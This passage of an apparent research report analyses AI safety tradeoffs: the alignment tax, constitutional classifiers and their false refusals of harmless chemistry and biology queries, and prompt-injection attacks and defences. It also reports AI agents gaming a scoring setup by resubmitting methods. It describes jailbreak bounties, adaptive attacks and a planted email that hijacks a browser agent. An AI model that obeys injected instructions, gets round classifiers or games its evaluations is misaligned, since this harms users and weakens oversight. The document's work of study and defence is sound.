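| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | 7, 8, 14 | "largely bypass" | not measured |
| Niu and colleagues | 7, 8 | "mitigating" | not measured |
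| Xie and colleagues | 7 | "effectively mitigates" | not measured |
| Sun and colleagues | 1.5, 7, 14, 671 | "effectively eliminating" | rose from 5% to 22% or 48% |

The paper that describes its result with the strongest verb is also the only one that tested for false refusals, and it found a large increase. The other three methods were not tested for this, so they are not necessarily better. Two of them used DirectRefusal, which contains only refusals, so an increase in false refusals would not be surprising.

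### A geometric theory of the tax

Three of these four methods depend on the idea that safety and ability correspond to directions inside a model, and that training for one harms the other only where the directions overlap. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) developed this idea into a mathematical theory.

At each layer, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, which is a point in a space with d dimensions. Let v be the direction in which the representation becomes safer, and c the direction in which some capability improves fastest, both with length 1. Safety training shifts the representation by δ. The shift has a maximum length B, which stands for the penalty that developers place on drifting too far from the original model. The safety gain and the change in capability are then

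ΔS = v · δ and ΔC = c · δ

If there are several capabilities, their directions together span a subspace. Young defines the tax rate τ as the squared length of the projection of v onto that subspace (roughly, the shadow that v casts on it). It is 0 if safety is perpendicular to every capability and 1 if v lies entirely within the subspace. With a single capability, τ = cos² α, where α is the angle between v and c. The largest safety gain available for each change in capability, which traces out the Pareto frontier, is

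ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

Take B = 1 and an angle of 120°, so that τ = 0.25.

| Change in capability | Largest safety gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 |
| −0.25 | 0.96 |
| −0.50 | 1.00 |

A developer can get 87% of the possible safety gain without losing any capability, but getting the last 13% means losing half a unit. Returns worsen in the same way for the invented models B and D at the start of this report. At 90°, the developer could get the whole safety gain without losing capability. In these terms, Niu and colleagues aim for the top row, where capability doesn't change.

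The tax rate doesn't show whether a safety gain lowers or raises capability, because squaring removes the sign. At 60° it is also 0.25, but the full safety gain comes with a capability gain of 0.5. The tax rate does give the amount of safety available with no change in capability, which is the same at both angles. Young describes angles near 0° as the hard case, in which any safety gain reduces capability by nearly as much. By the formula, however, safety and capability rise together near 0°, and the hard case is near 180°.

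The theory also predicts how the tax changes with model size. Some overlap is accidental, because a model has to represent more features than its space has dimensions. If the directions are random, 100 unrelated capabilities in 4,000 dimensions add about 100/4,000 = 0.025 to the tax rate, and doubling the dimensions halves that. This would fit Bai and colleagues' finding that large models had no alignment tax on most tests. Other overlap comes from the subject matter and would remain at any size. As examples, Young suggests persuasive writing, which draws on the same skills as manipulation, and advanced chemistry. Researchers could test the theory by measuring the angles before safety training and seeing whether the capabilities with the highest tax rates then lose the most.

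The paper contains no experiments, so its claims are not yet established. Young points out that the theory's agreement with earlier results is not evidence for it, because many other theories would agree with them too. Young also misdescribes one of those results, citing Huang and colleagues as showing that reasoning suffers more than other capabilities, when they tested only reasoning.

The theory depends entirely on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that a model stores concepts as directions in its internal representations. Decent evidence supports this assumption for refusal, but it may hold less well for finer distinctions, such as whether a chemistry question is about homework or a synthesis. The theory also covers only small changes to a model and average behaviour, and Young expects the tax for safety against deliberate attackers to be higher.

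### AI agents searching for remedies

People devised the four remedies above, but in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave the job to AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The three researchers chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery, compliance with jailbreaks and invented facts, and selected an open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters for each.

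For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model on three to five safety benchmarks, without showing the agent any of the test questions. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to 100% that the method closed, so a model that went from 60% to 80% closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so they had to improve every benchmark to succeed. They were not allowed to train on answers from stronger models.

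To limit the alignment tax, the researchers rejected any method that significantly lowered the score on MMLU (academic knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) or IFEval (following instructions). This check was pass-or-fail, so an agent gained nothing by avoiding a loss too small to be statistically significant.

The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark for each failure, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations of up to five turns, the trained models behaved better on almost every failure. The researchers detected cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a higher score by chance.

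For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans never saw a result and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues themselves say it is not a direct comparison. The agents' search was cheap, at about $4 an hour for an agent against $150 for a person. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and improved the safety score, which shows how hard the check was to pass.

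The researchers warn in their limitations section that their methods "may harm unmeasured capabilities", since they measured only three. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a second version of the study, says in its results that the chosen method "preserves general capability", where the other version says "largely preserves".

### How much a finding of no tax covers

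AIME24, which two of the four remedy papers use, has 30 problems. Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored 56.67% on it both before and after safety training, which is 17 problems right each time. With so few problems, the 95% margin of error on such a score is about 18 points either way. GPQA has 198 questions, which reduces the margin to about 7 points. These tests can detect the large drop in scores that Huang and colleagues saw, but not a drop of two or three points.

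How researchers run a test can affect scores even more than the test's length. Xie and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 19.2% on MATH500, while Niu and colleagues report 74.8% for the same model on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH500 comes. Differences in answer format, length limits or grading probably explain most of this gap. If so, some of the measured safety tax may also come from changes in how models present their answers rather than in how well they reason, as was probably true of InstructGPT's reading scores.

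The evidence also covers a narrow range of abilities, nearly all of them in mathematics, programming and exam questions, because these are easy to grade. None of the main results covers calibration, which RLHF damaged in GPT-4, or long tasks with tools, which are now a major use of AI. If Young is right that each capability has its own tax rate, finding no tax on mathematics is little evidence about persuasive writing. The remedy papers support the narrower claim that safety training need not cause large losses in mathematics, programming and science questions. That is still progress on the 31-point loss of early 2025.

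Most of this evidence comes from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Sun and colleagues trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, but the only general capability score they give for it in the main results is MMLU, which fell from 86.6 to 85.3. If safety training reduces capability less in larger models, results from small models overstate the loss. But larger models also have skills that small ones lack, and safety training could weaken those too.

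Chen and colleagues came closest to testing a commercial model. They had an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 write safety training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset, with around 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on their alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. In this experiment they also rejected any method that increased false refusals or the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Most work on the safety tax has not measured these side effects.

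## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and the published price of blocking harmful answers

Safety training changes the model, but a developer can also leave the model unchanged and have other models check its conversations. This keeps the model's abilities intact, but the checking takes computing power and blocks some harmless conversations. Anthropic has published figures for both drawbacks since 2025.

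A classifier sorts text into categories, here harmful and harmless. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues trained two to guard Claude. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as Claude writes it, and after every token (a word or part of a word) it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones, so the developer partly controls how many harmless answers are blocked.

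The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain English. The one for chemical weapons forbids help with producing or delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and permits subjects such as cleaning products and the chemistry of baking. A version of Claude that had not been trained to refuse wrote examples of both forbidden and permitted requests and answers. The researchers then translated and rephrased the examples, turned some into jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers on the result. Including the permitted subjects improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because the classifiers learned to distinguish more precisely between forbidden and permitted content.

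### A robust prototype and a cheaper successor

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively took part over two months. They were offered up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper's best estimate of their effort is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and the abstract's "over 3,000" is close to the lower end. None of the 113 reports they submitted got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. No tester got answers with detail similar to an unguarded model's on more than six questions, even across several reports.

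The paper uses a simple calculation to explain how safeguards could still help even if six answers in ten got through. Suppose a process has 50 steps, and an amateur has a 95% chance of completing each one with full instructions and a 50% chance with half the detail. If the guarded model gives full instructions 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise, the chance per step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 77%. The chance of completing all 50 steps falls from about 8% with full instructions throughout to about 2 in a million. Sharma and colleagues say this is only an illustration, since real amateurs could ask further questions and recover from mistakes.

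The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the company could not realistically have deployed it. For a second version, the researchers used a smaller model and a much longer list of permitted subjects. This version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing cost by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of computer-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

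The abstract attributes the hours of human testing to "early" classifiers and the small drawbacks to "enhanced" ones, but it reports them almost side by side and omits the 44%, so a hurried reader could easily think that one system had achieved both. The two systems also had different rules, and the 0.38 points are for chemical weapons alone. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the false refusal rate was about 1.74%. That is a better estimate of false refusals under the rules the testers had tried to break, although nobody had attacked this version directly.

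The 0.38-point increase corresponds to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the paper, says the increase was not statistically significant. The computing figure is an estimate based on applying the prices Anthropic charges for its models to 1,000 real exchanges.

The classifiers blocked chats about chemistry more often than the average chat. In a sample of 1,000 chemistry chats, Claude refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers also wrongly blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, compared with 1.5% of the easier chemistry questions in MMLU. These figures are in appendices, and the main text says only that the increase in refusals is "more noticeable" for chemistry. Larger classifiers generally blocked fewer harmless questions at the same level of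 robustness.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. The defence held for five days, but by the end four participants had answers to all eight questions, and one of the four had used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The company added this result to its original announcement.

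### Two-stage screening

Further testing showed that a classifier can miss harm if it sees an answer without the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the request and answer together. It needed 50% more computing than the older pair of classifiers, and most of the paper is about reducing the amount of computing needed.

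Their first remedy was to screen in two stages. A cheap classifier reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two classifiers per exchange, and f is the share passed on, then

average cost = c₁ + f c₂

The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it, so together they used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second on everything. False alarms in the first stage matter little because they lead to a check by the second classifier, not a refusal. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but a newer underlying model and technical improvements also contributed. The updated second-stage classifier by itself used three times less, so the screening accounts for roughly a twofold reduction.

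The final design replaces the first classifier with a linear probe, a formula applied to numbers that Claude computes anyway:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of Claude's internal activations at a given token, w and b are weights learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system then combines the two scores in nearly equal parts. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either alone.

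In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Production queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 |
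| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The last two designs are both on the Pareto frontier. The final one uses much less compute and has the lowest vulnerability rate, but it refuses more requests than the design before it.

Its lead in robustness is uncertain because it depends on a single vulnerability. At the older design's rate, testers would have found between three and four on average in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The evidence is firmer for the three newer designs together, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. All three read the request and answer together, so that change probably did help. Testing conditions also changed for the last two designs, when Cunningham and colleagues replaced half of the questions, gave testers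 the old ones for practice, and raised the top reward to $35,000.

### Choosing a baseline

The size of the improvement depends heavily on what one compares the final design with.

| Final design compared with | Computing cost | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, as published in 2025 | not directly comparable | 87% lower |
| Older design, rebuilt in 2026 | 29 times lower | 32% lower |
| Exchange classifier | 43 times lower | 32% higher |
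| Two classifiers in stages | 8 times lower | 39% higher |

The 2026 abstract reports a "40x computational cost reduction" and correctly names the exchange classifier as the baseline. But that classifier came from the same project and used more compute than the system it was meant to replace. United Nations University's *From ‘Catching Bad Words’ to ‘Understanding Bad Intent’*, a blog post about the paper, presents the 40-fold reduction as relative to the previous classifiers, but the table puts that reduction at 29-fold. The post also concludes that "you don’t have to choose between safety and usability".

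Both ratios describe the cost of the classifiers alone. Anthropic's summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, puts the new overhead at about 1% of the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7% before. If running the model alone costs 100, the total would fall from 123.7 to about 101, or by 18%. Even this comparison is loose, because the 1% is for Claude Opus 4.0 and the 23.7% is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a less expensive model on which the same classifier would add a larger percentage.

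The 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, is also Anthropic's figure. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals across 5,000 sampled conversations when the 2025 classifiers were used with the chemical-weapons rules. The 0.073% in the paper's table is the share of all production queries that a rebuilt version of the older design refused in its first week of use. That version had broader rules and new thresholds, set so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. If the two measurements are comparable, about nine tenths of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% came before any of the new designs. The summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of "harmless queries", but the paper's figure includes every refused query, so the rate of false refusals may be lower.

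### After the January 2026 result

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found no universal jailbreak. They took 30 hours to find the one serious vulnerability. Cunningham and colleagues write that "no defenses are perfectly robust", and list work still to do, such as training models to resist attacks themselves and teaching classifiers the boundary more precisely. They add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design without the probe. In the main text they report only that no single attack in the bounty programme got answers to all the questions.

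In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute announced what it believed was the first automated attack to succeed against constitutional classifiers. The hours of human testing are therefore weak evidence about attackers who can automate their search. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, the institute also found within hours a jailbreak for single exchanges with Claude Fable 5, released that June, and extended it to longer tasks within days. At the end of June, Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but that making any model fully robust was "probably impossible".

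According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic deliberately set the model's cybersecurity classifiers with a much larger "safety margin" than before, so that they would block many requests that were probably harmless. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained another classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges in the same announcement that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

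A blocked request now goes to a less capable Claude model, so the user usually gets a worse answer instead of none. The Interconnects newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no such fallback. This figure is hard to compare with a refusal rate of 0.05% of queries, because one session can contain many queries. If every session had 20 queries, refusing 0.05% of queries would affect about 1% of sessions.

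Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company then rewrote the constitution, with advice from outside experts, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced how often biology queries fell back to a weaker model by about 85%. People with questions about lab results or school biology benefited most. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so the company said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic defended the broad launch settings by saying that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

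### How much protection a false refusal buys

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, express the price of a defence as an exchange rate:

rate = fall in attack success ÷ rise in false refusals

The paper tested three defences that need no training. A self-reminder adds a note about safety after the user's message, and spotlighting marks the message as material to read, not instructions to follow. The layered defence combines both and has the model review its own answer before release. The test was adaptive, with ten attempts at each harmful request. The paper gives the rates for Qwen, and those for Llama can be calculated from its results. All changes are in percentage points.

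| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reminder | 14.0 ÷ 1.2 = 11.7 | 31.4 ÷ 14.8 = 2.1 |
| Spotlighting | 17.6 ÷ 2.8 = 6.3 | 16.4 ÷ 5.6 = 2.9 |
| Layered | 29.3 ÷ 10.0 = 2.9 | 36.0 ÷ 17.6 = 2.0 |

Bayoumi and colleagues conclude that robustness "is bought at a worsening rate". This is true on Qwen, where the average rates understate the decline. Moving from spotlighting to the layered defence adds 11.7 points of protection and 7.2 points of false refusals, or only 1.6 points of protection per point of false refusals. On Llama, the self-reminder has a worse rate than spotlighting and about the same rate as the layered defence, so the order seen on Qwen does not carry over.

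The rate of 11.7 would also change a lot with only a few more refusals. The self-reminder made Qwen refuse three more of the 250 harmless prompts. If it had made Qwen refuse five more instead of three, the rate would have been 7.0.

Reviewing the answer caused 16 of the layered defence's 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of its 64 on Llama. The changes to the prompt caused the rest. An earlier version first sorted requests with a classifier to try to spare harmless users those changes, but the classifier passed 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and these led to 73% of the successful attacks. Two-stage screening has the same weakness if the first stage misses too much, which is why Cunningham and colleagues set their first classifier to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

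The harmless prompts came from XSTest, another collection written to sound dangerous. The 2025 constitutional classifiers show how much the choice of harmless prompts matters. They lowered the success rate of computer-generated jailbreaks by 81.6 percentage points. Dividing that by the increase in refusals gives about 215 for ordinary traffic, 24 for chats about chemistry, and 3 for GPQA's chemistry questions.

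OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a tradeoff in monitoring a model's chain of thought. A developer can use a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a large one that reasons briefly. The smaller model reaches similar capability and is easier to monitor, but needs more computing. OpenAI calls this extra computing a "monitorability tax", though elsewhere in the post it uses the term for a small loss of capability. The researchers trained each model only once, so they could not tell how much the tax would vary between training runs.

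## Prompt injection: from near-zero failure rates to a problem called permanent

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers protect against users who want harmful answers. In a prompt injection, the user is harmless, and a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or document that an AI agent reads while working for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration with the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, but while working on it the agent came across an email planted by an attacker and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

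Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and use "direct" for attacks that someone types straight into the chat. It works because a language model receives everything as one stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a form on a website. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, since it only predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

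Refusing is often the right response to a jailbreak, but it is a poor remedy for prompt injection, because the user has asked for something legitimate and still needs it done. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how often attacks succeed, how often the agent finishes the user's task during an attack, and how often it finishes the task when there is no attack.

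### Near-zero results on fixed tests

Researchers have usually tested defences on fixed collections of known injections. A filter trained on similar examples can score almost perfectly on such a collection and still miss the same instruction when it is reworded. These tests are popular partly because they take little effort to run and are easy to repeat.

Researchers had already faced this problem with image classifiers. In the 2010s they found that small changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it, and many groups published defences. Re-tests in 2018 and 2020 broke many of these defences, often with variants of simple, known attacks. Researchers came to expect adaptive tests, in which attackers know how the defence works and have plenty of computing power. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that research on language models neglected this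 lesson, and that adaptive testing was worse there than it had been for image classifiers a decade earlier.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection had failed under adaptive testing. Most of these defences had been published with near-zero failure rates.

In June 2026, he and colleagues compared static and adaptive attacks on seven existing defences, using two small open models. On Qwen3-4B, the best static attack against each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the best adaptive attack. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

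The table shows some of the Qwen results, this time averaged over all attacks of each kind. PIGuard is a filter that labels incoming text as clean or malicious. MELON compares the agent's behaviour with a hidden second run. MetaSecAlign trains the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text. RETA, the paper's own method, trains the model to check each action against the user's request.

| Defence | Static attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | User's task finished under adaptive attack | Task finished with no attack |
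|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 65.4% | 63.9% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 69.2% | 64.9% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |

The static and adaptive columns are not strictly comparable. Adaptive attacks take a lot of resources to run, so the researchers used only 40 cases, compared with 420 for the static attacks, and chose cases in which the undefended model was already vulnerable. This could exaggerate the gap between the columns. Comparisons within the adaptive column avoid this problem. In that column, attacks succeeded slightly more often with PIGuard than with no defence, although PIGuard had looked nearly perfect against static attacks.

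On Qwen, MetaSecAlign did better than the undefended model in every column, so the defense, if anything, improved the agent's performance on its tasks. On Llama, it finished slightly fewer tasks than the undefended model when there was no attack. RETA stopped more attacks than MetaSecAlign but finished the user's task less often, and both are on the Pareto frontier. According to He and colleagues, RETA sometimes rejects harmless information that the task requires, and its extra reasoning makes the agent slower. The abstract's phrase "preserving most utility" is fair, because out of 97 tasks without an attack, RETA finished one fewer than the undefended model on Qwen and three fewer on Llama.

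RETA's low failure rates under adaptive attack come from tests by its own developers. They used six kinds of adaptive attack, more than most earlier papers, but many image defences that were later broken had also passed their developers' tests. The evaluation also leaves out attacks that persist over many conversations, for example through an agent's memory.

Training a model on more attacks can make it more vulnerable to some unfamiliar ones. In a pilot experiment, He and colleagues added computer-generated attacks to a model's training data. The success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, because most of the new examples were variations on two templates. The paper concludes that this training "fails to improve robustness" against unfamiliar attacks, which is too harsh, since the average success rate over five such families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. But the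 model also finished 12 fewer of the 97 ordinary tasks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes the same lack of variety at companies that hire or build attackers to test their systems, where a large collection of successful attacks may contain one attack many times over.

### From stopping attacks to limiting the damage

By the end of 2025, official descriptions of prompt injection had become much more pessimistic than the abstracts of most defence papers. On 8 December, David C wrote that it may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that database injection can be. He called it a residual risk that organisations have to manage, and warned them to beware of products that claim to "stop" it. He advised organisations that cannot tolerate the remaining risk to consider not using a language model for the job.

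Two weeks later, in a post about a security update to its Atlas agent, OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and wrote that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI had trained an AI attacker to find weaknesses in the agent, and then trained the agent to resist the attacks it found. The company expressed optimism that repeating this cycle would reduce the risk, and described the agent's power and its larger exposure to attack as a "tradeoff". The post gives no failure rate from before or after the update, so readers can't tell how large the problem is.

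OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argues that if some attacks will always succeed, developers should limit what a deceived agent can do. The post distinguishes a source, through which an attacker can influence the agent, from a sink, an ability that becomes dangerous under that influence. For example, a web page may be the source, and the ability to send data to another website may be the sink. ChatGPT has a safeguard that tries to detect when the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and prompts the agent to find another way.

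One objection is that the comparison with scams excuses a technical flaw. Scams persist because people can be deceived, which is not the fault of any software company, whereas prompt injection succeeds because of how language models process text, and companies chose to connect these models to inboxes and bank accounts. David C supports part of this objection, describing the flaw as a property of the technology and warning that companies are adding language models to most applications before dealing with it. Something similar happened with databases and websites, and a decade of break-ins followed before safer designs became normal.

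OpenAI replies that successful attacks now look like ordinary deception. The March post reproduces part of an email that reads like a routine message about staff records. In testing, it worked 50% of the time with one particular request from the user. Recognising such an attack is about as hard as recognising a lie, and the agent often lacks the context to do it. Even a model that could separate instructions from data perfectly would still have to determine which data to trust. The comparison also suggests precautions such as limiting what an agent can do, just as a company limits the refunds its customer-service staff can give in case they are fooled.

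This is a good argument about how to design agents, and the UK agency gives much the same advice. It is less helpful for deciding who should bear the losses. A company that limits refunds still pays for the fraudulent ones, whereas an agent's user may lose money or private documents. OpenAI also asks users to keep agents logged out of accounts where possible and to avoid broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". Following this advice makes the agent safer but less useful, a loss that would not appear on a capability benchmark.

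### Anthropic's figures for browser agents

Anthropic has published failure rates for its browser agent since first offering it to a small group of users. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, quoted the original figures that August. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" for an agent acting without supervision. Anthropic did not recommend unsupervised use, and by default the agent asked for approval before risky actions.

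In November 2025, Anthropic reported a 1.4% attack success rate for a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, with improved safeguards, against an attacker that could adapt and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Few other results in this report came with a warning as plain as the one in Anthropic's announcement, which described prompt injection as "far from a solved problem" and even a 1% rate as a "meaningful risk".

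The later figures show that the warning was justified. Newer models had a failure rate of zero on the old test even without extra safeguards, so Anthropic replaced the test with a harder one that used attacks by professional testers. It then retested Opus 4.5.

| Model | Test | Without extra safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | old | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | new | 17.6% | 16.7% |
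| Opus 4.8 | new | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Opus 5 | new | 3.7% | 0% |

The old-test figures come from the November announcement, the new-test figures for Opus 4.5 from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, and the rest from the company's system card for Opus 5. The new test of Opus 4.5 used the strongest safeguards Anthropic had in November 2025. They had appeared to stop more than four fifths of otherwise successful attacks, but they stopped about one in twenty when the attacks were stronger. Some details of the testing also changed, such as whether the model reasoned before acting, so the stronger attacks may not explain the whole difference.

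Better safeguards produced most of the later improvement. In the July 2026 system card, Anthropic describes a mode that combines probes, which scan incoming text for injections, with a classifier that checks each action before the agent takes it. Opus 4.8 almost never failed in this mode, though it was very easy to hijack without the safeguards.

The Decoder's headline for the 0% result, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, is much bolder than Anthropic's, although the article explains that the result depends on the extra safeguards. The test had 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. With zero failures in 129 scenarios, the true failure rate in similar scenarios could still be up to about 2.3%, and attackers can invent different ones. Anthropic still calls prompt injection "a moving target". Its announcement also reports that 0.3% of attacks succeeded against another model,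 Fable 5, with the same safeguards. It does not report how often the classifier blocks harmless actions, so it is unclear how much the improvement interferes with ordinary use.

A low rate per attempt can also hide a large risk from persistent attackers. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an outside test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. They were lower because attempts are not independent. Some situations are easy to exploit, while in others nearly every attack fails.

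The Opus 5 system card gives both kinds of figure. In its coding test with probes switched on, 0.18% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 4 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic notes that the attacker had 200 attempts per scenario, more than a real attacker could usually make without being noticed. However, the attacking system was trained against earlier models, and one trained directly against Opus 5 might have done better.

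### The position in late 2026

Security researchers continued to get past defences against prompt injection during 2026. In June, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days. Anthropic's browser agent was among the targets.

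OpenAI began to publish more figures. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. The 0.05% is not a held-out result, because the direct attacks came from GPT-Red, an AI attacker whose attacks OpenAI had also used to train GPT-5.6. The indirect figure matters more for agents, since they spend much of their time reading other people's text.

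*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives figures that OpenAI published in October. The model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded. That is a modest improvement on GPT-5.6 if the two tests are comparable. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Anthropic found a larger difference between companies than between these two OpenAI models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. Developers can evidently still make a lot of progress on prompt injection, though they expect never to solve it completely.

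### CaMeL and a guarantee with limits

A failure rate covers only the attacks that somebody has tried. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich instead proposed CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a defense that guarantees certain attacks cannot succeed, however they are worded. The tradeoff is that some tasks become harder or impossible.

CaMeL builds on an idea of Willison's and uses two language models. The planner sees the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but never the contents of emails, files or web pages. It writes a short program for the whole task. For a request to summarise some meeting notes and email them to Anna, the program might be:

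```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
summary = reader("Summarise these notes", notes)
send_email("Anna", summary)
```

Ordinary software then runs the program line by line. The second language model, the reader, processes the notes but has no tools, so it can only return text. If the notes contain an instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger, the reader may return a strange summary, but it can't add a line to the program, and no existing line forwards files.

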